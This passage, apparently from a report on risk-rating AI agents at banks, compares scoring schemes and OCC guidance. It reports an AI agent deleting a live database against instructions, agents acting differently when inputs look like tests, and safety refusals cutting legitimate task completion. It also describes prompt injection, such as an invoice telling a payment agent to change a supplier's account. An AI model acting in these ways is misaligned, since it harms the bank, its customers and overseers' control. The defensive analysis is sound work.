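AIVSS = (B + uplift) × m.

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include whether the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps long-term memory and whether it can modify itself. The multiplier t is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The value of m is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

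Suppose a customer can word a complaint so that the refund agent credits money it shouldn't, and that this flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3. The agent scores 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. It scores 0.5 for its limited tools, and 0.5 each for context, unpredictability, incomplete logs and short-term memory. With 0 for the other three factors, F is 4.5. If someone has demonstrated the attack and the bank has no safeguards,

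uplift = 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05,

and the final score is 7.4, which OWASP rates High. With partial safeguards it is 6.1, or Medium.

These scores are for one flaw, and the refund agent might have several. OWASP advises against averaging their scores. Instead, a committee uses the scores and its own judgement to classify the agent as high, moderate or low risk. AIVSS therefore doesn't produce a tier that a bank could compare directly with ARC's.

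The uplift is most useful for a flaw with a low CVSS score. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over many conversations. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the final score is 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or giving it less autonomy, because fixing the flaw alone would do little.

For severe flaws, the agent's features hardly change the score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 points to add, so a nearly powerless agent and a fully autonomous one get almost the same result, even though they could expose very different amounts of money at a bank.

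Safeguards lower the score. Since m multiplies the whole score, the maximum of 10 falls to 8.3 with partial safeguards and 6.7 with strong ones. Critical starts at 9.0, so no flaw can be rated Critical once the assessor accepts that the bank has partial safeguards. OWASP tells assessors to assume there are no safeguards unless the organisation can prove otherwise, and a bank would need to follow that instruction strictly. OWASP also calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and open to revision.

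### Permissions, reversibility and drift in the four schemes

| Scheme | What it rates | Permissions | Reversibility | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | A whole agent | Scores for action authority and the systems it reaches | One of twelve scores | Left out |
| Degree of Autonomy | A whole agent | Tool score, worth at most 8 of 38 points | Irreversible tools get twice the weight | Measured separately from the tier |
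| AURA | An action in its context | Only if the assessor includes them | Included in the sample case | Left out |
| AIVSS | A security flaw | One of ten factors, besides the CVSS score | Not among the ten factors | Left out |

None of the schemes has a fixed place for spending limits. If the bank raises the refund cap from $200 to $2,000, the agent stays in the same ARC tier because it was already in the highest-risk one. Its Degree of Autonomy score changes only if the business raises the impact score. Under AIVSS, its tools still count as limited in scope. In AURA, a higher amount could raise the score of an individual refund, but only if the assessor has included a dimension that reflects the amount. A bank using any of these schemes should keep the dollar calculation described earlier alongside the score.

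Reversibility affects an agent's rating much more under ARC than in the Degree of Autonomy score. Under ARC, an agent whose actions change from partly reversible to irreversible moves straight into the highest-risk tier. In the Degree of Autonomy score, reclassifying refunds from reversible to irreversible adds one point out of 38. Neither scheme distinguishes a payment that the bank can reverse within five days from one it can reverse within an hour.

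Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC does not cover drift, and tell users to rate an agent again after changes to its abilities, tools or deployment. OWASP also calls for a new assessment at scheduled reviews and after changes such as a new model, tool or method of attack. These rules give the bank no way to detect an unannounced change by a supplier or a gradual rise in refunds, so it would have to add its own monitoring.

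AURA could make drift harder to notice. To save time, it stores the score for each action and reuses it when the same action comes up again. If a supplier replaces the language model, the stored score may reflect how the old model behaved. The bank could avoid this by deleting the stored scores after every change to the agent's configuration.

### What the designers tested

Liu and colleagues demonstrate ARC with seven profiles, one for each type of agent, and say that the scores are illustrative. Four profiles are in the highest-risk tier and none is in the lowest. The other three are in the middle tier, including a coding tool that only suggests text for a programmer to accept. This suggests that few of a bank's agents would qualify for light testing under ARC, although the profiles are not a sample of real agents.

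AURA's example is a web agent that creates accounts and fills in forms. The agent gets a gamma score of 58, scoring highest on consent, autonomy and reversibility, so it pauses to confirm the user's email address and identity before submitting. Satta Chiris and Mishra list fewer unintended registrations among the benefits they observed, but give no counts. The example shows how the method works but provides no evidence that the method prevents harm.

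*Recursive Governance* has the only simulation, with 17 invented agents and 15 connections between them. When the agent that executes trades fails its test, the graph method blocks the six agents that depend on it and leaves the other ten running. The rule guarantees this result, so the simulation confirms that the software works but can't show whether blocking those six was the right decision.

In the simulation, the graph and the drift monitor also seem to support each other, but only because the researchers added artificial drift to exactly the seven agents that had failed or been blocked. A harder test would have included an agent that drifted with no failure upstream and one that kept working normally after an agent it depended on had failed.

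OWASP works through ten scenarios. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical. After the uplift, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. High scores are to be expected because the scenarios illustrate serious risks and assume no effective safeguards, but a security team that saw mostly Critical and High ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

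Small judgements can also change these ratings. In the example where an attacker changes the assistant's goals, OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But under OWASP's definition, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get a full point. Agents that can change only their own prompts or settings get half a point, which seems to fit this assistant better. Scoring it that way would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from High to Medium.

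OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and describes the result as external validation. The respondents ranked ten categories of risk, putting access-control failures first and goal manipulation close behind. In OWASP's worked scenarios, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten, possibly because OWASP chose a mild example in which the assistant only gives inaccurate answers. The survey provides little evidence about whether the formula works, because the respondents had helped to build the scoring system and ranked types of risk without scoring any agents.

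None of the four documents reports how often two people would give the same agent the same score, or whether agents with high scores later caused more incidents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may get different results from ARC. A bank could at least use the two-rater test described earlier to measure agreement before using any of these schemes to decide how much testing an agent gets.

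## How bank supervisors and banks rate agents in practice

Bank supervisors have begun to publish methods for sorting AI systems by risk. The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, is the first from a US federal bank regulator. It gives bank examiners a framework for the generative AI and agents that the agencies left out of SR 26-2 in April. The framework's four risk tiers depend partly on permissions and reversibility.

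### The status of the OCC's framework

The name "Super Intelligence" is misleading, because the OCC (2026) uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. The OCC took the name from a recent executive order. All three invented agents would fall under the term, including the one that only writes drafts.

The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, and nothing in it is an enforceable standard, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC expects to update the text regularly. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that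 a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the payment agent pays the wrong supplier, that is an operational risk, and if the refund agent misstates a fee, that is a compliance risk. Examiners should also allow for the bank's size and complexity and focus on the uses that could do the most harm.

A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. But they can't issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", merely because a bank departs from it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the FDIC have required such a finding to be based on either an actual violation of banking or related law or an imprudent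 practice that creates a material financial risk.

If the payment agent had no emergency stop, an examiner could raise that as a concern, but the gap alone would not justify a formal finding. If the gap exposed the bank to a large enough loss, the examiner could issue a finding before the bank lost any money. A possible loss of $500,000 a day might be large enough at a small bank but far too small at a large one.

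### The factors behind a tier

The OCC suggests that a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest list of factors. Several, but not all, of these factors clearly distinguish the three invented agents.

| Factor | What it covers | How the invented agents compare |
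|---|---|---|
| Consequence and impact | Harm to customers or the bank from a wrong action | Highest for the payment agent, lowest for the drafting agent |
| Reversibility | Whether the bank can undo the action | Drafts always, refunds usually, instant payments rarely |
| Autonomy | Whether the agent acts without a person | Only the drafting agent depends on an employee to act |
| Permission scope | The data, systems and actions it can reach | Widest for the payment agent |
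| Data sensitivity | How private or valuable the data are | The refund agent reads customer accounts, the drafting agent only policies |
| Explainability | Whether the bank can trace an output to a reason | Little difference, because they share a model |
| Provenance | Who built and supplies the system | Little difference, for the same reason |
| Interdependencies | What other systems rely on it | The supplier system uses payee records that the payment agent can edit |

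Explainability matters most where the law requires a reason. A US bank that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice explaining why, so a credit agent whose decisions can't be traced to reasons creates a legal problem even if those decisions are good.

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says that the OCC's method "scores each use case on several factors", while Greenberg Traurig writes that the OCC does not prescribe a mandatory scoring formula. Both can be true, because a bank can rate an agent on reversibility, autonomy and other factors without a rule for adding up the ratings. Because the OCC labels both its method and its tier definitions "illustrative", a bank can't calculate its agent's official tier the way it can calculate a Degree of Autonomy score. Someone has to judge which tier's description fits best.

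Behavioural drift is not among the listed factors but falls under monitoring. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may set its metrics and alarm thresholds according to how much it expects an agent's behaviour to vary and how fast the agent changes. This agrees with the earlier recommendation to use drift as a trigger and leave it out of the tier. Drift could still lead to a new tier if the bank treats it as a material change. A new language model would surely qualify, but the bank has to decide whether a slow rise in refunds does.

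The OCC also uses the term "scope drift" for an agent moving beyond its approved purpose. Mayer Brown explains that, to make this detectable, a bank may write down the agent's purpose "in terms that can be tested", including which actions need approval and when the agent must stop or escalate. If the bank approved the refund agent only to correct duplicate charges and the agent refunds a late fee, the OCC would let examiners treat this as a control failure, even if the customer deserved the money and the refund was below the $200 cap. A PSI calculated from tool calls would show nothing unusual, so the bank would have to compare its logs with the written purpose.

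### The four tiers

Crowell & Moring reproduce the tiers and the OCC's examples. Tier 1 is the highest-risk tier, as in *Recursive Governance* but not in ARC.

| OCC tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, critical (highest-risk) | Acts directly, with little or no reversibility, high financial or customer impact, and at least partial autonomy | Autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds, market access |
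| Tier 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, with a person monitoring and moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts, code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| Tier 3, moderate | Supports decisions, with a person approving, limited data sensitivity and reversible effects | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
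| Tier 4, low (lowest-risk) | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data, and stays under full human control | Internal productivity tools, general code assistance, answering employees' questions |

The payment agent is in the highest-risk tier, for which the OCC gives autonomous payment agents as an example. The refund agent fits Tier 2 best if staff monitor it, because it acts directly but the bank can usually recover the money. The drafting agent fits Tier 4 if it sees only internal policies, though a cautious bank might choose Tier 3 because its drafts can reach customers. Unlike ARC and the Degree of Autonomy score, the OCC's tiers separate the refund agent from the payment agent.

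In the examples, code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, depending on whether it can affect internal code or access to data. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, whatever the vendor calls it.

Releasing a fraud hold is a less obvious choice for the highest-risk tier, because the agent sends no money itself. But once the agent lifts the hold, a thief may be able to move the money out of reach. This is another action that looks easy to reverse but can have an irreversible result.

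The profiles contain no dollar amounts, so it is unclear whether raising the refund cap from $200 to $2,000 would change the refund agent's tier. They also combine several features without a rule for agents that have only some of them. If the payment agent used ACH, where the bank can reverse some errors within five banking days, it would still have high financial impact and act alone, but it would no longer have "little or no reversibility". Examiners might disagree about whether to keep it in Tier 1 or move it to Tier 2.

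A more basic problem is that the tiers take into account human oversight, which is a control. If an employee had to approve every payment, the bank could argue for a lower-risk tier, which can cause the instability that Kiritz and colleagues warned about. A bank can avoid this by recording one tier with the approval step and one without it. It should use the tier without approval to decide how much testing the agent gets. Anyone who wants to remove the approval step could then see which tier the agent would be in without it.

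### Supervisors outside the United States

Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore address their texts to banks and rely more on the older ideas of materiality and complexity.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its approach in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The statement is not a rule, but the PRA expects these banks to tier models by materiality and complexity. Complexity can include how hard a model is to explain. Permissions and reversibility are not separate factors, so a bank would have to count the payment agent's half a million dollars a day under materiality.

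Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI models and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its suggested rating factors include a model's autonomy, its effect on customers, size and complexity. Autonomy distinguishes the drafting agent from the refund and payment agents, which both act alone, so the bank would have to distinguish those two by the money at stake.

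In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that explicitly cover AI agents. Under the proposal, a bank would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity, and how much the bank relies on it. Reliance includes how much autonomy the AI has. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses that bank's risk.

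Of the four supervisors' frameworks, the OCC's is therefore the closest to a rating based on permissions and reversibility, although it requires the least of banks. All four supervisors rely mainly on monitoring to catch changes in a system's performance.

### What a tier changes

A tier is useful only if it changes how the bank treats the agent. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC attaches no fixed controls to its tiers. Under the OCC's general principle, uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, closer human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failure. A bank could apply that principle to the three invented agents as follows.

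| Control | Drafting agent | Refund agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | An employee sends every draft | Large or unusual refunds | Every payment and every edit to a payee record |
| Value and rate limits | None on money | $200 each, 500 a day, one per customer per day | $10,000 each, 50 a day, five an hour |
| Validation | A small fixed set of cases | 400 cases with several runs each | About 3,000 varied runs, plus attacks |
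| Monitoring | An occasional sample of drafts | Daily refund share and a CUSUM | Immediate alerts for new payees and unusual amounts |
| Suspension | After a review | Refunds stop if the review finds a fault | Payments stop at the first alarm |
| Fallback | Employees write their own drafts | Trained staff issue refunds | Staff send urgent payments by a separate route |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating an agent once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with prompts or updates. The agent's tier should therefore determine how often the bank repeats the tests as well as how many cases it runs. Morrison Foerster adds that validation may also depend on how much the agent relies on a supplier's model. If the supplier updates that model continuously, even the drafting agent may need frequent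 tests, though they can be short.

Monitoring has to cover rare failures as well as averages. Suppose the refund agent handles 500 refunds a day and gets 99.9% of them right, which leaves one wrong refund every two days. That success rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. The bank could ignore them for a week if each one credited $5 too much, but not if each one credited a stranger and revealed a customer's name.

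The OCC also points out that an agent can keep running normally while it does the wrong thing. Most software alarms detect outages, so they would miss an agent that is running normally but sending money to a thief. The OCC's suggested safeguards include circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when some measure passes a threshold, and kill switches, which let a person stop it. Either should work by cancelling the agent's credentials or blocking it in the payment system. A message telling the agent to stop is not enough, because an agent under an attacker's control may ignore it.

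Stopping an agent leaves its work undone, so the bank also needs a tested fallback. If a refund takes an employee five minutes by hand, 500 refunds take about 42 hours, or a day's work for about five people. If a payment takes ten minutes, 50 payments take a little over eight hours, or about one person's day. The refund agent is in a lower-risk tier but would be much harder to replace at short notice, so the bank can't plan its fallback by tier alone.

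The bank may also have to repair the harm. According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that after an agent makes a mistake, the bank should find every affected customer, work out what each one lost, and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. If the refund agent had told customers the wrong overdraft fee for two weeks, correcting its prompt would help only future customers. The bank would also need logs that identify everyone who received the wrong answer.

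The bank keeps all of these duties when a vendor runs the agent. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank generally remains accountable, even for a model that the vendor has licensed from a company with which the bank has no contract. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists questions that a bank could settle with its vendor, such as whether the vendor must give notice of material changes and whether the bank may test, restrict or shut off the system. If the bank can't shut off a vendor's payment agent itself, it should add the vendor's response time to the detection time in its loss estimate.

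### Agents that belong to customers

Some agents that access a bank's systems work for its customers. A customer might give an agent her online banking password and ask it to pay her bills. Because the bank doesn't control these agents, the OCC distinguishes them from agents provided by the bank's own suppliers.

Crowell & Moring reports that some banks restrict access by agents that use a customer's login, and that some are revising their customer agreements to cover what agents do. The firm gives no figures for either.

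A tier based on permissions, reversibility and drift works poorly for agents that customers choose themselves. The bank can't record a baseline for an agent it has never tested, and the customer may switch agents without telling anyone. The bank also doesn't know what else the agent can reach, such as the customer's email. But it controls what the login allows. If the bank gave agents a separate login with a limit of $500 a day and no right to add payees, it would know the most that any customer's agent could send in a day, whatever model the agent used.

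A separate login would also help in disputes. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, treats authorised and unauthorised transfers differently. If an agent sends $400 to the wrong person, the customer may say she never approved the payment. Crowell & Moring warn that giving an agent access does not by itself settle whether she authorised the transfer. The answer may depend on her instructions, how the agent got access and who operates it. A bank will struggle to answer these questions if its records don't show whether the agent or the customer made the transfer.

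### What human approval protects and what it costs

Requiring approval before an agent acts is the most disputed control, because it can prevent an irreversible loss but takes away much of the time the agent saves. The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice between them may depend on how serious and reversible the action is, how autonomous the agent is, and how many actions it takes.

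Watching the payment agent is not enough, because it could send all 50 payments before an observer had finished reading about the first. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC recognises this weakness in oversight arrangements that leave too little time to intervene. A limit of five payments an hour would give the observer some time, but each payment would still be final once it settled, so only approval beforehand can stop the first bad payment.

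If an employee's time costs $60 an hour and she needs four minutes to compare a payment with its invoice, checking fifty payments a day costs $200, or $50,000 over 250 working days. If an attacker took control of the agent for a day, the unrecovered loss would be $450,000, and an employee who caught half of the bad payments would save $225,000. Approval would therefore pay for itself if such attacks happened more than once every four and a half years. No bank knows the true frequency, but its risk committee can discuss whether that rate is plausible.

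The same calculation gives a very different result for refunds. A reviewer who spent two minutes approving each of 500 refunds would cost $1,000 a day. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the average refund is $50. The bank then credits $250 a day by mistake and fails to recover 10% of it, or $25. It also spends $15 of staff time on each of the five recoveries, which brings the cost of the errors to $100 a day. Even if the reviewer caught every error, she would cost ten times what she saved. If she reviewed only the 5% of refunds that were largest or went to new accounts, she would cost $50 a day and probably still see most of the fraud attempts.

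These estimates assume that the employee checks each payment. The OCC warns against reducing her role to "a nominal click". National Law Review explains that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the agent proposes. Large numbers of approvals make this harder. If the employee spent ten seconds on each payment instead of four minutes, the daily cost would fall from $200 to about $8 and the bank would still have 50 recorded approvals to show an examiner, but she would no longer have time to open the invoices.

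Approval records can't show whether she is checking. If she has approved 1,000 payments in a row, the agent may have made no mistakes or she may have missed them all. A better test is to add fake payments with wrong account numbers to her queue and have the payment system discard any she approves. If she catches eight out of 20, her detection rate is about 40%. In the earlier example, the payment agent's average loss over the worst 1% of days was $45,000 without review, and the bank would accept $20,000. A 40% detection rate would lower the loss only to $27,000. She would need to catch at least 56% of the bad payments, and 20 fakes are too few to confirm that a rate near 56% meets that minimum.

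*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* gives similar advice for computer security. It tells managers to expect approvers to trust an agent's proposals too readily, to have someone recheck a sample, and to budget for the hours that approvals take. It also recommends that permission to act without approval should expire unless a named person renews it, and that the organisation should reconsider it after a set number of mistakes, such as two reversed actions in a quarter. An expiry date would suit a bank well because someone would have to review even an agent that has caused no alarms.

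The same guide sets approval separately for each type of action, which can let a bank protect more money with the same amount of review. Suppose the payment agent edits five payee records a day. Checking each edit takes four minutes, for a daily total of 20 minutes and $20. Each edit can redirect payments from the supplier system, which sends $3 million a day, so checking the edits protects six times as much money as the 200 minutes spent reviewing the agent's own payments. A bank that can't review everything the agent does should start with the payee records.

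## Whether a rating can hold when behaviour changes with the prompt

A tier is useful only if the agent keeps acting much as it did when the bank tested it. This is a reasonable assumption for the mortgage default model, which takes the same few inputs for every applicant, so a validator can check how its estimate changes as income or loan size rises. But the refund agent takes ordinary language, and two customers with the same complaint rarely describe it in the same words. A different phrase, an old message in the agent's memory or an instruction hidden in an attachment could each change what the agent does.

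The bank can test only a tiny share of these inputs, so its tests may not predict what the agent will do next. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this definition does not yet work for agents. People have not agreed on what counts as failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. There is also no fixed set of tasks for calculating a failure rate, and the software, data and users around the agent keep changing.

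This objection combines several causes of changing behaviour, and more testing helps with only some of them.

| Cause | What differs between two runs | Do more test runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing in the input | Yes |
| Sensitivity to wording | The words, but not their meaning | Yes, if the tests use realistic wording |
| Prompt injection | Someone has added instructions | They find weaknesses but can't rule them out |
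| Suspicion of a test | Signs that the work isn't real | Only if the tests look like live work |

### Random variation

Rabanser and colleagues measured random variation by running each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task. The tasks included 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, and 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on websites. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but effects such as rounding and server load can still change a result.

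For each task, they calculated a consistency score,

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average scores were modest at best, even for the newest models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability did.

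Random variation is the least serious problem for a rating. A bank can measure it by repeating its tests, and it largely averages out over many cases. If 1% of 500 daily refunds go wrong at random, the bank should expect about five bad refunds a day and rarely more than ten.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model reword each task five times, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Most agents coped well when the researchers made some tool calls fail, but rewording affected some models much more than others.

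Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on the general tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow fewer valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the effect of a misreading. If they are right, giving the refund agent fewer tools would make its behaviour steadier and also reduce the harm it could do.

The bank should compare results case by case after rewording the prompt, as it should after an update. A new wording could make the refund agent start failing 20 of its 400 test cases and start passing 20 others, which would leave its accuracy unchanged.

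The bank also has to separate the effect of wording from random variation. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats them as independent, because an agent can be consistent on identical inputs but fail when someone rephrases them. Suppose an agent passes a case in all five runs with the original wording, but in only three of five with a new one. If wording made no difference, two failures in ten runs would both fall in the second group 22% of the time. The bank would need more runs, or the same pattern in many cases, before attributing the failures to the wording.

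### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

The wording of the bank's own instructions matters too. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated tasks, such as deleting files without checking whether anyone needed them. They used the records to test nine models in three ways.

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
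|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether an action is risky, from a short description | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record shows a risk | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky action, without causing a risk | 5–26% |

Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the low execution rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. They also used a language model to simulate the tools and judge the results. The knowledge rates may overstate what the models know, since every action was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models tested are old, the newest dating from early 2025.

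A bank has to test a refund agent by watching how it handles a case, not by asking it about refund policy. The bank also has to test the exact prompt it will use. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's execution pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, but GPT-4o mini's only from 8.5% to 26.8%.

### Prompt injection

Attackers, unlike customers who word a complaint oddly, are trying to make the agent fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in the emails, documents and code that agents read. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

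Such results soon go out of date as models and attacks change, so the organisers keep repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists rounds up to August 2026 and says the scenarios include unintended financial transactions. A bank that uses one of these rates in a rating should record the rate's date.

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, each with three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each of the nine combinations faced 450 attacks, and 1,517 of the 4,050 attacks (37%) succeeded. The average success rate was 4.4% against Claude Opus 5, 49.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of harness made much less difference, with average success rates within 5.4 percentage points of each other.

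The 37% is not comparable with the competition's 3.2% because Kuang and colleagues kept an attack only if it had already worked in at least two of three trial runs, while the competition counted every failed attempt. Neither figure is an estimate of how often criminals would succeed against a bank.

Kuang and colleagues also show how an average can hide a serious weakness. They sorted the attacks into 45 combinations of where the instructions entered and what harm they were meant to cause. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 that entered through network content and aimed to destroy data or systems succeeded in 17 of 30 runs. That combination accounts for more than a quarter of all successful attacks on the model.

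Resisting attacks can also keep an agent from doing its legitimate work. Kuang and colleagues attribute part of Claude Opus 5's low rate to safety mechanisms that refused or interrupted risky operations. Under attack, the model completed at most 30% of its legitimate tasks with two of the harnesses, and 73% with the third. An attacker who couldn't steal money through the refund agent might still be able to stop it from working.

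### Behaving differently during a test

An agent may also act differently if its input looks like a test. A test case can contain clues, such as a customer named "Test User", a balance of exactly $1,000 or an account with no history. If training rewarded the agent's model for caution on cases like these, the agent may handle them more cautiously than real customers' cases, even without any intention to deceive.

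The effect of an agent treating a prompt as a test is harder to measure than the effects of the other causes, because any measurement is another test. A bank can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested but, as with drift monitoring, it can't fully trust that reasoning. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If the agent treats all 3,000 test cases as tests, clean runs show only how it behaves when it treats a case as a test.

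A better check is to run the same cases through the test system and the live queue, with the payment system discarding the results of the live ones. Suppose the payment agent fails in 0.1% of its test runs. If it failed at the same rate in the live queue, 300 disguised cases would produce three or more failures less than 1% of the time, so a bank that saw that many should suspect that the agent behaves differently there. Fewer failures would not prove that it behaves the same, because the agent may have responded to signs of a test that the bank failed to remove.

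### Why sampled tests give no bound on attacks

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the payment agent's failure rate, but the bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests.

If one input in a million made the payment agent send money to a stranger, a random sample of 3,000 inputs would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. At 50 payments a day, ordinary invoices would trigger the fault about once in 80 years of working days. But an attacker who found such an input could use it immediately, and again on every later payment until someone stopped the agent.

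In symbols, testing on sampled inputs estimates the average loss,

Σ p(x) × L(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with input x and L(x) is the loss it causes. An attacker looks for the input with the largest L(x), however small its p(x) was during testing. No number of random tests can put a limit on that loss, because an input the bank never tried could always be worse.

Hiring people to attack the agent is more informative, but the success rate per attempt still doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and share what works. They may also be able to practise on the same language model where the bank can't see them.

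### Average-case and worst-case ratings

An average-case rating uses the loss the bank expects in normal operation, while a worst-case rating uses the loss if every action the agent takes is wrong. The table shows unrecovered losses, based on the earlier figures for refund errors and recovery, and on the assumption that one payment in 1,000 sends $10,000 to the wrong account.

| Invented agent | Average day | Day under an attacker's control |
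|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | $25 | $10,000 |
| Payment agent | $450 | $450,000 |

Attacks would cost the bank more than the payment agent's ordinary errors if they happened more than once in 1,000 days. For the refund agent, the threshold is once in 400 days. A new model that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut the payment agent's average loss to $45 a day, but the agent's worst day would still cost $450,000.

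A worst-case rating ignores likelihood. An agent that resists most attacks gets the same rating as one that resists few, so the rating gives staff no reason to choose the safer model. It makes sense to set the tier by the worst case, because the tier determines how much protection the agent needs, and to use the average case to choose between models and estimate the cost of errors.

### Rating the limits on the agent

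One way to keep a rating stable when behaviour changes with the prompt is to rate the agent's permissions and the irreversibility of its actions. For example, a payment system's limits apply whatever the prompt, so a bank that has also accounted for what its agent can reach through other systems doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour to rate it.

A rating can hold when behaviour changes with the prompt only if something outside the language model enforces the limits on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) calls limits written in a prompt "advisory" because they work only if the model complies.

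Szpruch and colleagues also warn against relying on a second language model to check the first, since it may accept the same plausible mistakes. Tang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model review each proposed action, which raised the execution pass rate to between 45% and 80%, depending on the model. The improvement is large, but even the best system failed a fifth of the time, so the bank should treat the reviewer as a control that lowers residual risk, not as a hard limit.

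Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an outsider uses text to make the agent act with the authority of the person who gave it its task. They recommend checking every tool call when the agent makes it, including the source of the content that prompted it. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction for the payment agent to change a supplier's account number. The agent has valid credentials, but nobody at the bank asked for the change, so the payment system should refuse it. Surapani and colleagues name this kind of enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps, so a bank can't assume its existing software does it.

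Even well-enforced limits leave some harm uncapped. The drafting agent can't send money, but a misleading draft could persuade an employee to do so. Losses can also add up across agents that each stay within their limits. Because the refund and payment agents share a language model, one attack might work on both, in which case their combined unrecovered loss would be $460,000 in a day.

### Rating a configuration within a range of inputs

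Another response is to rate a named configuration for a stated range of inputs and withdraw the rating outside that range. Banks already restrict ordinary models in this way, for example by using a loan-default model built for salaried borrowers only on those borrowers.

For the refund agent, the range might be complaints about card charges, in English or Spanish, of up to 300 words and without attachments. Ordinary software can check the length and language, look for attachments, and send any other case to an employee. To support the rating within this range, the bank could test its 400 cases in six wordings, five times each. This takes 12,000 runs, but staff need to read only the cases whose results change.

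How narrow the range should be depends on how much damage errors would do. Suppose 10% of each agent's cases fall outside the range and the agent would get 5% of those wrong.

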